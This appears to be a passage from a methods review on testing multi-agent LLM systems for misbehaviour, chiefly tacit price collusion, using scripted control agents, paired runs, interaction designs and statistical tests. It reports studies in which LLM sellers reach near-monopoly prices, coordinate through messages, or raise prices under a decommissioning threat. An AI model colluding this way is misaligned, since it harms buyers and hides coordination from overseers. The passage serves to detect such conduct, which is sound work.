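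The later version, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), has more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Both versions suggest also recording what the background players earn, since a fall in their earnings can reveal that the focal agents have gained at their expense. In a test for misbehaviour, these earnings may matter more than the focal agents' own score. If two LLM sellers raise their profits by cheating scripted buyers, they will look like excellent traders when judged by their own score alone.

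*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extends the resident and visitor modes to language models. It reports on a 2024 contest that used five kinds of text-based situation, including haggling over fruit and organising a strike. The organisers designed background players around patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation, and kept some of these players hidden until the final evaluation. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, so hiding the final partners seems to have mattered.

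Both evaluations compare a few fixed mixes. A fuller design varies the share of scripts step by step. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, which studies a prisoner's dilemma with about 600 players on a network. They replaced some LLM agents with scripts that cooperated or defected at random, tried several shares and settled on 20 per cent. The mixture resembled human players more closely in some respects, but the LLM agents still responded to their neighbours' choices differently from people.

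Results like these need to be compared with the effect of mixing alone. On a regular grid, the LLM agents cooperated 29 per cent of the time, while the random scripts cooperate half the time. With one-fifth scripts, average cooperation should be 0.8 × 29 + 0.2 × 50, or about 33 per cent, even if no LLM agent changes its behaviour. As the share of scripts grows, the average should move in a straight line from the all-LLM average to the all-script average, and a bend in the line means that some agents are responding to the mix. Recording the LLM agents' behaviour separately, according to how many scripted partners they have, is even better.

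Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also used a statistical baseline, in which every player cooperates at random at the average human rate. They measured how far each simulated population was from the human one in the spread of individual cooperation rates. On the more irregular of their two networks, the random players were closer to the humans on this measure than the LLM agents were, with a distance of 0.074 compared with 0.091.

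Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, connected GPT-4o to a standard simulation program so that LLM-driven and rule-based agents could share one environment, for example as ants in the same colony. Such a set-up makes it easier to mix the two types of agent, and lets the experimenter change the mix without changing anything else.

Comparing the scripts' earnings with the LLM agents' earnings within a mixed run is risky because of interference between them. In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, for example, whoever pays less into the pool always has the higher expected payoff within the group (unless the catastrophe is certain), even if paying less makes the whole group miss its target. It is sounder to compare runs with different mixes of scripts and LLM agents.

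The position of the scripts matters too. Huynh and colleagues put each model's players in adjacent seats for all ten games of a setting, and they acknowledge that this mixes up the effect of the model with the effect of the seat. Assigning seats at random for every run avoids the problem. Random placement is essential on a network, where an agent with 16 neighbours has far more influence than one with two.

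### Replacing one agent

To estimate what a single LLM agent contributes, the experimenter can run the game, then replace that agent with a script and run it again with everything else unchanged. The estimate includes the effects of the other agents' reactions to the script, which the experimenter usually wants to include.

A replacement effect can be large even when the difference in behaviour is tiny. In the game of Huynh and colleagues, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six seats, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so if the other five contributed exactly their share, the total was 118 instead of 120. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tends to contribute slightly more than it needs to, could make up Qwen's shortfall.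 The effect of the same replacement may therefore be quite different in another group.

"Everything else unchanged" is harder to achieve than it sounds. A simulation gets its randomness from a generator that produces a long list of numbers from a starting value, the seed. Using the same seed for both runs is supposed to give them the same luck, for example the same buyers with the same values. If it works, the gain is considerable. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the average difference over M pairs of runs:

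variance = (Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)) / M.

If the outcomes with the change (Y₁) and without it (Y₀) have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, paired runs need only a fifth as many repetitions as unpaired runs for the same precision. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, report more than tenfold savings in some disease simulations.

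But the same seed only guarantees the same list of random numbers, and each part of the simulation takes the next number on the list when it needs one. Buffalo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vaccine that has no effect. The simulation draws one extra number per vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, so everyone after that gets a different number than they would have without the vaccine. A script that picks random prices could cause the same problem in a market, because it would use a number each round that the LLM agent did not, and different buyers would then arrive in later rounds.

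Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and the name of the event, such as "value of buyer 3 in round 12". The event then gets the same number no matter what happened earlier. An easy way to check the pairing is to repeat an all-script run with one script making an extra random draw that it ignores. If any outcome changes, the pairing is broken.

Pairing the environments perfectly does not stop the language model's output from varying. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of one to two percentage points between runs even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness by making the model always choose its most likely next word. Small numerical differences on the servers can change a word, and later text builds on that word.

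The solution is a control replay, in which the LLM agent keeps its seat and plays again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, did this with Werewolf, a game in which players discuss and vote on which of them are secretly werewolves. They saved 30 games at the start of each day, rewrote one player's messages in simpler or richer language, and replayed the day. They also replayed it without rewriting anything, and 14.2 per cent of the other players' votes changed anyway. With simpler language, about 16 per cent changed. The difference from the control replays was 2.1 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but someone who had compared the simpler-language replays only with the original games might have attributed all the changed votes to the wording.

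Testing a scripted replacement therefore requires at least two replays from the same starting point, one with the script and one with the original model. Li and colleagues also stored every model reply up to the first rewritten message and reused those replies in all versions of the day, so that differences could arise only after the change. After that point, the other agents need to generate new replies.

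### The two-by-two comparison

Combining the designs makes it possible to ask whether two LLM agents do something together that neither does alone. Take a market with two sellers, each of which can be an LLM agent or a script. Y is the collusion index averaged over both sellers, and these values are invented for illustration:

| | Seller 2 is an LLM agent | Seller 2 is a script |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 is an LLM agent | 0.75 | 0.20 |
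| Seller 1 is a script | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If seller 2 is a script, making seller 1 an LLM agent raises the index from 0.05 to 0.20, an effect of 0.15. If seller 2 is an LLM agent, the same change raises the index from 0.20 to 0.75, an effect of 0.55. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

interaction = [Y(LLM, LLM) − Y(script, LLM)] − [Y(LLM, script) − Y(script, script)]

= Y(LLM, LLM) − Y(LLM, script) − Y(script, LLM) + Y(script, script)

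= 0.75 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.40.

If each LLM agent added 0.15 to the scripts' 0.05, two of them would reach 0.35. They reach 0.75, and the extra 0.40 appears only when the two LLM agents interact. Economists have made much the same comparison using German petrol stations that did or did not adopt pricing software.

The example also shows that replacement effects do not add up, so they cannot be used as shares of the blame. Replacing either LLM seller alone in the top left market lowers the index by 0.55, but replacing both lowers it by 0.70 rather than 1.10.

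A positive interaction is consistent with coordination but does not prove it, because nonlinear demand can also produce one. Suppose that LLM sellers always charge 1.72 and scripts always charge 1.49, regardless of their rivals' prices. In the two-seller version of the pricing game, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92, the index is about 0.76 with two LLM sellers and 0.06 with two scripts, much as in the table. In a mixed market, the cheaper seller takes most of the customers, and the index is only about 0.27. The interaction is also about 0.27, roughly two-thirds of the 0.40, and it comes entirely from how buyers respond to prices.

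One remedy is to calculate the interaction for average listed prices as well as for profits. In this example the price interaction is zero, since 1.72 − 1.605 − 1.605 + 1.49 = 0. Another is to repeat the four combinations, replacing the LLM seller with a script that always charges the LLM seller's average price. The profit interaction in those runs comes from demand alone, so only the amount by which the original profit interaction exceeds it needs explaining.

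Measuring the interaction in prices does not help if the script itself causes it. An LLM seller might open at 1.92 and change its price only when it loses customers. Two such sellers stay at 1.92 because neither loses customers. Against a script that undercuts its rival every round, the LLM seller loses customers and cuts its price, the script cuts again, and both end up at the script's minimum of, say, 1.05. Two scripts also end up there. The interaction in prices is then 1.92 − 1.05 − 1.05 + 1.05 = 0.87, although the LLM sellers are not working towards any common goal. Most of it arises because the script starts price wars.

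If the script always charged 1.47, the same LLM seller would start with few customers but lose no more, so it would stay at 1.92 and the interaction would vanish. At least two scripts are therefore worth using, including one that does not react to its rival. An interaction that appears with both is much harder to dismiss. If it appears only with the undercutting script, the LLM sellers' responses to price cuts need a closer look, because a cautious seller and one that punishes defectors can behave alike.

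### How many runs

Agents in the same run share a history, so their results are not independent. If one seller starts a price war, the profits of all the others fall with it. With m agents per run and a correlation of ρ between any two agents in the same run, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

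With eight agents per run and a correlation of 0.5 between agents within a run, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. Twenty runs produce 160 agent records, which carry as much information as about 36 independent records (160 / 4.5). Treating all 160 as independent makes the margins of error less than half as wide as they should be.

Adding agents to each run provides little extra information. At a correlation of 0.5 between agents in the same run, eight agents provide as much information as 1.8 independent agents, and a thousand provide as much as just under two. Learning more requires more runs. Counts of individual actions can overstate the sample size even more than counts of agents. Bhandary and colleagues analysed about 18,700 announcements, but one run can produce fewer than 800, so they probably had only dozens of independent observations.

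A pilot study can estimate the correlation using the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between runs divided by the total variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same statistic for reporting how stable an agent's benchmark results are over repeated trials. The simplest approach, though, is to reduce each run to one number, such as its average collusion index, and analyse only those numbers, which requires no estimate of the correlation.

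The required number of runs depends on the standard deviation of that number between runs, σ, and on the smallest effect worth detecting, δ. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level,

runs per combination ≈ 7.85 × k × σ² / δ²,

where k is 2 for a simple comparison between LLM runs and script runs, and 4 for the interaction, which has four uncertain averages in it. If σ is 0.25 and δ is 0.20, a simple comparison needs about 25 runs of each kind. The two-by-two needs about 49 runs of each of its four combinations, or 196 in all.

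Scripts take so little compute that the experimenter can simulate the all-script market thousands of times and treat its average as known. This lowers k to 3 and the requirement to about 37 runs for each of the other combinations. If neither the scripts nor the market use any randomness, one all-script run is enough. Otherwise, a single run is a poor baseline. The archived rule-based market in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* used one seed, so its result doesn't show how much the outcome would have varied with another.

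### Tests and thresholds

A permutation test suits this data because it makes few assumptions about how the results are distributed. Suppose there are ten LLM runs and ten script runs. If the type of agent made no difference, all 184,756 ways of assigning the labels "LLM" and "script" to the runs would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a difference between the groups at least as large as the observed one. The test must shuffle labels between whole runs, not between individual agents or rounds.

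The test also shows when an experiment is too small. With three runs of each kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10, however large the difference.

For paired runs, the equivalent is to flip the sign of each pair's difference at random. Li and colleagues flipped all the differences from one game together. The same method works for the two-by-two comparison if the experimenter plays all four combinations with every seed. Each seed then gives one value of the interaction, and the experimenter tests whether the average of these values is further from zero than random sign flips would typically make it. Shuffling labels among the four combinations would be a mistake, because that tests whether the type of agent matters at all, not whether there is an interaction.

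Besides the outcome measures, the experimenter should fix the scripts, the number of runs and the threshold for raising an alarm before the main runs. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose their 20 per cent share of random agents after seeing how well different shares matched the human data. This is fair because they present the result as exploratory, but choosing the share this way in a test for misbehaviour would let an experimenter pick whichever mix looked most or least suspicious. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, labelled each contest scenario with the skills it should require, such as persuasion or negotiation, before any team had entered, so the results could not influence the labels.

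The threshold also has to allow for the number of tests. If an experimenter runs 15 independent tests and there are no real effects, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 54 per cent. Li and colleagues ran 15 tests on the effect of simpler and richer language, and three gave p-values below 0.05, the smallest being 0.009. They then applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The smallest became 0.13, and they concluded that none of the effects was statistically significant.

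An effect can have a low p-value and still be too small to matter, so the threshold should also include a minimum effect size. For the two-seller market, the rule might be to raise an alarm only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the interaction in prices lies above 0.10, with both the fixed-price script and the undercutting one. The experimenter can test this rule before paying for any LLM runs by substituting first fixed-price scripts and then deliberately collusive ones for the LLM agents. Only the collusive pair should regularly set off the alarm.

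## When scripted agents change the behaviour being measured

Because a scripted seller is also a competitor, it takes customers, moves prices and gives the LLM agents something to react to, which can change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. Experimenters ordinarily assume that this does not happen. In *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, Wang describes how eBay tries out a new feature with an A/B test, showing it to some randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest. The comparison relies on the no-interference assumption, which is that each user's outcome depends only on that user's own assignment.

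This assumption fails when sellers compete. Suppose two scripted sellers each sell 50 units a day. The experimenter replaces one of them with an LLM agent, which sells 64. Of the 14 extra sales, ten are to customers who would have bought from the other seller, and four are to customers who would have bought nothing. The remaining scripted seller now sells 40.

The difference between the two sellers is now 24 units, but the LLM agent has gained only 14. Ten customers switched sellers, and the comparison counts each of them twice, once as the agent's gain and once as the script's loss. If both sellers were LLM agents and equally good at attracting each other's customers, the switching would cancel out and each would sell 54 units, a gain of only 4.

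Interference can reverse the sign of an effect. In the two-seller pricing game, two sellers who charge the competitive price of 1.47 earn 0.22 each per round, and two who charge the monopoly price of 1.92 earn 0.34 each. But if one charges 1.92 and the other 1.47, the higher-priced seller earns 0.12 and the lower-priced one 0.37. An experimenter who looked only at the mixed market would conclude that charging the high price reduces profit, although it raises profit when both sellers do it. In *Price Experimentation*, Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues (2023) derive the conditions under which a price test gets the sign wrong, so that a firm following the result would lower its profit. They also show that splitting units equally between the two conditions allows a full correction.

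### Evidence from online marketplaces

The classic example is Blake and Coey's 2014 analysis of an email campaign on eBay. Users who received the emails competed in auctions with users who did not, so some of the first group's extra purchases were items the second group would otherwise have bought. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) reports that Blake and Coey concluded that ignoring this competition roughly doubled the campaign's estimated effect.

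Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured the problem directly on Airbnb. They sorted 2.6 million listings into clusters that tended to attract the same guests. Then, for several days in March 2019, they raised guest fees on about half of the listings and lowered them on the rest. In a quarter of the clusters they assigned the fee to each listing separately, and in the others they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee.

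Higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when listings were assigned separately, but by 0.277 when whole clusters were assigned together. About a fifth of the first estimate therefore came from interference, probably because guests who saw both kinds of listing side by side switched to the cheaper ones. The true share may be larger, since guests could still compare listings from different clusters.

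Hosts seem to have played little part in this. In the month before the experiment, only 21 per cent viewed any competing listing in their area. LLM sellers often see every rival's price in every round, so an agent experiment can have interference through the agents' reactions to one another as well as through customers, as on Airbnb. Interference from the agents' reactions is harder to correct because it depends on what they have learned or inferred.

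*Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that the bias also depends on which side of a market is scarce. If customers are scarce and listings are plentiful, one customer's booking hardly affects the next customer's options, so randomising customers is safe. If listings are scarce, randomising listings is better. The same reasoning applies to scripted and LLM buyers who share a run. If stock is unlimited, they will not take goods from one another, but they can still affect one another if sellers adjust prices in response to what buyers do.

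### Remedies that carry over

Marketplaces have three main ways of reducing interference. The most useful for agent experiments is to randomise whole markets, which here means putting scripts and LLM agents in separate runs. Simulated runs share no customers, so they avoid the interference that remains on Airbnb because guests move between clusters. This design also reduces statistical power, as it does on Airbnb, where Holtz and colleagues note a substantial loss.

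The second remedy is a switchback experiment, in which the whole market alternates between conditions over time. It works badly if the effects of one period carry over into the next. On Airbnb, for example, guests may return for days or weeks before they book. Carryover also affects LLM agents, because their recent history and notes still describe the previous condition after a switch. Erasing this memory would remove most of the carryover, but each period would then be little more than a short new run. Switchbacks make more sense in a live market, which nobody can restart.

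Two-stage randomisation also suits these experiments. The experimenter first assigns each market a share of participants to treat, then chooses those participants at random. In a four-seller game, the experimenter could assign each run zero to four LLM sellers and then draw their seats at random. The experimenter can then compare the mixes and see what happens to the scripts as more of their rivals are LLM agents.

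Johari and colleagues also study two-sided randomisation, which assigns both customers and listings to treatment or control and applies the change only when a treated customer meets a treated listing. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) proposes a way of analysing such data that tends to underestimate small effects, whereas the usual estimate tends to overestimate them, so the two together give a rough range. Two-sided randomisation could work in one-to-one bargaining, where each pair negotiates separately. It would not work where a seller posts one price for everybody, because that seller cannot be a script for some customers and a language model for others.

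### A/A tests

In an A/A test, both arms get the same agents, so any difference must come from chance, the seats, or a mistake in the software or statistics. With scripts, an experimenter can run thousands of these tests with very little compute. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, about 5 per cent of them should show a difference.

A much higher rate means something is wrong. For example, if the analysis treats eight agents in the same run as independent when the correlation between them is 0.5, more than a third of the A/A tests will raise a false alarm.

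An A/A test with LLM agents costs more but also covers the model's own randomness. It is worth running because two copies of a model can get quite different results in a single run, for instance if one happens to cut its price first.

Passing an A/A test does not rule out interference. In the example with two sellers, both scripts would sell 50 units in the A/A test, so there would be no difference between them. The misleading gap of 24 would appear only after an LLM agent replaced one of the scripts. To detect interference, the experimenter has to make the same comparison in two ways, as Holtz and colleagues did. In an agent experiment, the experimenter would compare the gap between LLM agents and scripts within mixed runs with the gap between all-LLM and all-script runs.

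### A tournament of pricing algorithms

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, put LLM agents into markets with learning algorithms, scripts and one another. In most of these markets, the cheapest seller gets all 1,000 customers, and sellers who tie share them. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and customers pay at most 0.36. The price index is 0 at a price of 0.10 and 1 at 0.36. Most sellers choose from 21 evenly spaced prices, so undercutting by one step no longer raises profit once prices fall to slightly above cost. With two sellers, any price up to 0.126, an index of 0.10, counts as competitive.

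As a benchmark, Bichler and colleagues held a tournament of seven learning algorithms. Each played against every other and against a copy of itself, for 10 million periods with ten random seeds. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended at competitive prices. The three exceptions show that the market's rules alone do not always push prices down.

The most striking exception was UCB (upper confidence bound), a bandit algorithm, which learns only from the profit on the price it chose. UCB records the average profit from each price, adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and picks the price with the highest total. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the ceiling, with an index of 0.93. One possible reason is that identical algorithms without randomness try the same prices at the same time, so neither observes the higher profit from undercutting the other. This cannot be the whole explanation, because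 UCB also kept prices above the competitive range against PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with an index of 0.25.

An experimenter who used only UCB as a baseline would have found near-monopoly prices without any LLM agents and might have dismissed similar prices among LLM agents as normal. All seven algorithms learn, so none is a scripted control.

The tournament also ran much longer than the LLM experiments. Three of the seven algorithms use the rival's prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned. Markets without these three took a median of about 640,000 periods to settle, while the LLM agents played against learning algorithms for at most 2,000 periods. The benchmark therefore shows how the algorithms price once markets settle, rather than in the time the LLM agents had.

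Bichler and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two main set-ups. In one, the agent chose a price every period after seeing the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices. Two such agents charged 0.322 on average. In the other, the agent saw only a summary of its own results, and every 25 periods it set the probability of charging each of the 21 prices. Two of these agents charged 0.113, a competitive price.

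Further tests in the two-seller pricing game showed that much of this gap came from differences in information. Summarising the history lowered the price index from 0.97 to 0.53, and hiding the rival's prices as well lowered it to 0.31. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price did not lower it. An LLM agent and a control could therefore behave very differently just because they receive different information.

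The agent with the summary also provides a clear case of interference. Against four learning algorithms, it took 71 to 72 per cent of the sellers' total profit, mostly by charging less than its rival. Towards the end of these runs, it earned about 12 to 20 per cent of the monopoly profit. The agent therefore looks like an excellent choice for one seller, but when two copies of it shared a market, each earned only 2.5 per cent of the monopoly profit.

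The LLM agent's behaviour may not require much strategic reasoning. Bichler and colleagues fitted a simple search rule to it. The rule favours recently profitable prices, avoids prices far above the current one and changes slowly. They then put the rule in the agent's place against the same opponents. The rule's closing prices differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, although the rule contains no model of the rival.

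### Scripts that follow the LLM agent

The study also used simple scripts as extra controls. One raised its price by a step after every sale and lowered it by a step after every period without one. From period 3, the LLM agent that saw its rival's prices charged the same price as this script. They shared the customers, which the script counted as a sale, so it raised its price and the LLM agent followed. Both reached the price ceiling in period 21 and stayed there.

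The script could have done this without a language model, although it looks like an LLM agent teaching a simple program to collude. Two copies of the script that both open at cost will also tie, rise together and reach the ceiling in period 21. Over 100 periods, each would earn an average of 0.45 of the monopoly profit, the same as each seller earned in the run with the LLM agent. But if the two copies open one step apart, they will swap places forever and never rise. An all-script control for this run would therefore need several combinations of opening prices.

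Another script always charged one step less than its rival's last price. The LLM agent raised its price back to the ceiling every five periods and then lowered it ahead of the script, so it was the cheaper seller 78 per cent of the time and took 84 per cent of the profit. Two copies of the script would have driven prices down to cost, so the LLM agent clearly changed the outcome here. Each of these results comes from a single run.

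Bichler and colleagues tested the same kind of LLM agent against several opponents in the two-seller pricing game, where the index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

| Opponent | Runs | LLM agent's price index | Opponent's price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the LLM agent | 3 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Script that undercuts by one step | 2 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Script that charges the monopoly price | 3 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
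| Learning algorithm that uses the rival's prices | 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first row is in effect an A/A test. Two identical agents differed by 0.20, so a difference of that size between unlike agents would mean little with so few runs. The gap between 0.04 and 1.04 is much too large to dismiss as noise, so the same LLM agent looks perfectly competitive or fully collusive depending on its opponent.

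The undercutting script sets its price just below the LLM agent's last price, so the agent effectively sets both prices. The agent earns the most when both are near the monopoly level, so it can profit from charging a high price without threatening the script or reaching any understanding with it.

The index of 0.44 against the fixed monopoly price also has an innocent explanation. That script charged about 1.94, and the most profitable single-round reply to that price is about 1.67, which gives an index of 0.43. An auditor who took 0.44 as a sign of partial collusion would be attributing the effect of the script's high price to the LLM agent.

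In a mixed run, the LLM agent's price should therefore be compared with the most profitable reply to the script, which is not always the competitive price. The two are the same if the script charges the competitive price of 1.47, because that price is the best reply to itself. A competitive-price script would therefore be a useful addition to the set, but it would be uninformative in the winner-takes-all market, where a seller whose rival charges cost earns nothing at any price.

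### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about sellers that do not respond to their rivals. It studies a winner-takes-all market with two sellers, no costs and prices up to 1. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that its long-run average profit is at least what any single fixed price would have earned. The other is a scripted agent that ignores its rival and draws its price from the same distribution in every round.

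Suppose the script picks every price between 0 and 1 with equal chance. If the learning seller charges p, it wins the customer whenever the script's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − p. Its average profit is

p × (1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5. The algorithm therefore settles there and earns 0.25. The script wins in the half of the rounds when its own price is below 0.5. Its average price in those rounds is 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per round overall. Customers pay 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

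The random prices make it unprofitable for the learning seller to cut its price further. It would win more often, but it would lose too much on the sales it would have won anyway. Neither seller punishes the other, and the script cannot detect a price cut.

The script can raise prices much further by drawing its own prices from a distribution under which the learning seller earns about the same from any price between roughly 0.37 and 1. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes the learning seller prefer a price near the top of that range, which the script usually undercuts. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' calculations, each seller then earns about 0.37, so customers pay about 0.74 of the monopoly price.

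The paper also proves that such an arrangement can be stable. If the learning seller uses a stricter type of no-regret algorithm, there is a fixed distribution for which neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm. This challenges the view that high prices must come either from threats or from sellers who fail to maximise profit. By contrast, when both sellers use one of several common no-regret algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level.

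A script can therefore help cause the prices it was meant to test. Random pricing is the oldest and simplest control, and it is harmless in a separate run, but in a mixed run it can keep another seller's price high even when that seller is only trying to earn as much as possible. The theorem does not apply directly to LLM agents, which are not guaranteed to have low regret, and the bounds that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove for the general case are small. But the same mechanism appears in the case of the LLM agent that charged about 1.67 against a fixed monopoly price.

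### Using scripts to measure spillovers

Interference can also be useful. A script that always charges the same price behaves identically in every run, so if its profit changes, something else in the market must have changed. The harm or benefit that the LLM agents impose on it is

spillover = script's average profit in mixed runs − script's average profit in all-script runs.

In the four-seller pricing game, take a script that always charges the competitive price of 1.33. The table shows what it earns per round as LLM agents replace the other three scripts, if these agents charge either the monopoly price of 2.05 or a very low 1.14:

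| LLM sellers in the market | Script's profit if they charge 2.05 | Script's profit if they charge 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

With three LLM sellers, the spillover is +0.19 at the high price and −0.04 at the low one. A cartel benefits any seller outside it, because customers switch to that seller to avoid the cartel's high prices. A positive spillover on a scripted seller can therefore be a warning sign of collusion. Profits change nonlinearly in this example, but only because of demand, since no seller responds to another.

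High prices harm buyers, so an experimenter who wants to measure that harm needs to script the buyers too. In Bichler and colleagues' market, the customers already follow a fixed rule of buying from the cheapest seller at any price up to 0.36. When the LLM agent met the undercutting script, the script earned 0.11 of the monopoly profit. Two copies of the script that both opened at the ceiling would have averaged 0.06 each over the same 86 periods, so the LLM agent's presence raised its rival's profit by about 0.05 of the monopoly profit. The customers would have kept 88 per cent of the possible gains from trade with two scripts, but kept only 31 per cent with the LLM agent in the market.

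An undercutting script is harder to interpret than a fixed-price one because its prices depend on its rival's. Some of its extra profit comes from the LLM agent's high prices and some from its own response to them. Even with a fixed-price script, the spillover measures only the effect of the LLM agents' conduct, not the reason for it. The +0.19 would be the same whether three LLM sellers had agreed on a price of 2.05 or each had arrived at it by mistake.

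## Testing for coordination

The simplest tests for coordination measure only outcomes, such as high prices or missing trades. They require a reliable estimate of the outcomes uncoordinated agents would produce in the same market, which is often unavailable for LLM agents.

### High prices and missing trades

Struski and colleagues put LLM traders into a double auction modelled on one of Vernon Smith's experiments with people. The 11 buyers had private values from 0.75 to 3.25 dollars, in steps of 0.25, and the 11 sellers had costs over the same range. The equilibrium price is 2.00 dollars, with six trades. Each run had five rounds, and each trader could trade once per round. In each of up to 300 turns per round, the software picked a trader at random to make an offer. There were ten runs for each model, and the table gives the lowest and highest round averages:

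| Model | Efficiency | Trades per round | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36–0.67 | 2.2–3.8 | 1.82–2.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58–0.83 | 3.3–5.4 | 1.94–2.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.79–0.91 | 5.5–6.2 | 2.13–2.33 |

No model's market converged fully on the equilibrium. GPT-5.4 mini's came closest, and its average price fell from 2.33 to 2.13 over the five rounds.

The GPT-5.4 markets had far too few trades, and a cartel that restricts sales would also have this effect. But their prices stayed close to 2.00, and buyers held back as much as sellers. Most traders improved the best offer by one cent at a time and waited for the gap between bid and ask to close. If the best bid is 1.50 and the best ask is 2.50, closing the gap takes about 100 offers, a third of the round. A script that always improved the best offer by one cent could also run out of time, without coordinating with anyone.

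Gode and Sunder's random traders, who never traded at a loss, reached an average efficiency of 98.7 per cent, well above that of all three models. The comparison is only suggestive, because Gode and Sunder's markets had different values and costs and fewer traders, and the LLM traders were free to lose money. Random traders would probably do well in Struski and colleagues' market too, since they jump to a new price each time instead of moving by a cent, but this would need to be tested.

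Struski and colleagues warn against treating high prices and one-cent undercutting as signs of collusion, because LLM traders may miss the equilibrium without colluding. In the GPT-5.4 mini markets, for example, more than 90 per cent of the improvements to the best ask were one-cent cuts, while nearly 40 per cent of the improvements to the best bid were larger than 25 cents. Buyers who concede faster than sellers will push the price above 2.00 even if the sellers are not cooperating with each other.

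The warning is aimed at *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), which gives one-cent cuts in a stalled market as an example of tacit collusion. Its auctions had five LLM buyers, who valued each lot of metal at 100 dollars, and five LLM sellers, whose cost was 80 dollars. Each trader could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. A second language model read the sellers' private reasoning and scored it for coordination from 1 to 4. Sellers could message one another in ten sessions but not in the other ten.

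The sellers' reasoning scored higher for coordination when they could send messages, and their asking prices became more alike over time. The market results are harder to interpret:

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | 90.52 | 87.71 |
| 95% interval | 88.06–92.87 | 86.18–89.69 |
| Sellers' total profit | 450.60 | 612.82 |
| 95% interval | 380.92–521.33 | 385.01–919.44 |

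Sellers with messages charged slightly more and earned less than sellers without them. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests about 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The intervals overlap for both price and profit, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

With five identical buyers who value the good at 100 dollars and five identical sellers whose cost is 80, supply equals demand at every price between 80 and 100. Agrawal and colleagues treat the midpoint, 90 dollars, as the competitive price, but it is only the price that splits the gains evenly. When a message from a chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average price rose to 96.26 dollars, which is still within the range where supply equals demand.

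Scripts could show how far the price moves through bargaining alone. The sessions opened with random asks between 95 and 100 and random bids between 80 and 85. If scripted sellers started at 97.50 and came down by 0.50 a round, while scripted buyers started at 82.50 and went up by 1.00, they would meet at 92.50 after ten rounds. That is higher than the price the LLM sellers got with messages, and the only reason is that the scripted sellers concede more slowly than the buyers. Comparing sessions with and without messages is therefore better evidence than comparing the price with 90, since only the messaging changes.

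### High prices without collusive profit

Sellers may not benefit from a high price. Lee tested four models in 11 market compositions, running each composition 20 times. Four compositions used a single model, six paired two models, and one included all four. The all-GPT markets had the highest average price, 2.62, but a negative collusion index, mainly because so many buyers left without buying.

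At the joint-monopoly price of 2.05, 76 per cent of buyers buy something, but at 3.00 only 7 per cent do. Prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 of the 20 all-GPT markets and fell below cost in two. The agents' written plans contained no profit calculations and mostly consisted of a rule to stay near rivals' prices and adjust when the gap grew too large, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

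These sellers depended heavily on one another, but their dependence served no shared goal. Buyers still fared about as badly as under a full monopoly. A script that follows the average rival price with small random errors would be a good control here, because its prices would also drift. But they would be as likely to drift down as up, so random drift probably does not explain why prices rose in 14 markets and collapsed in only two.

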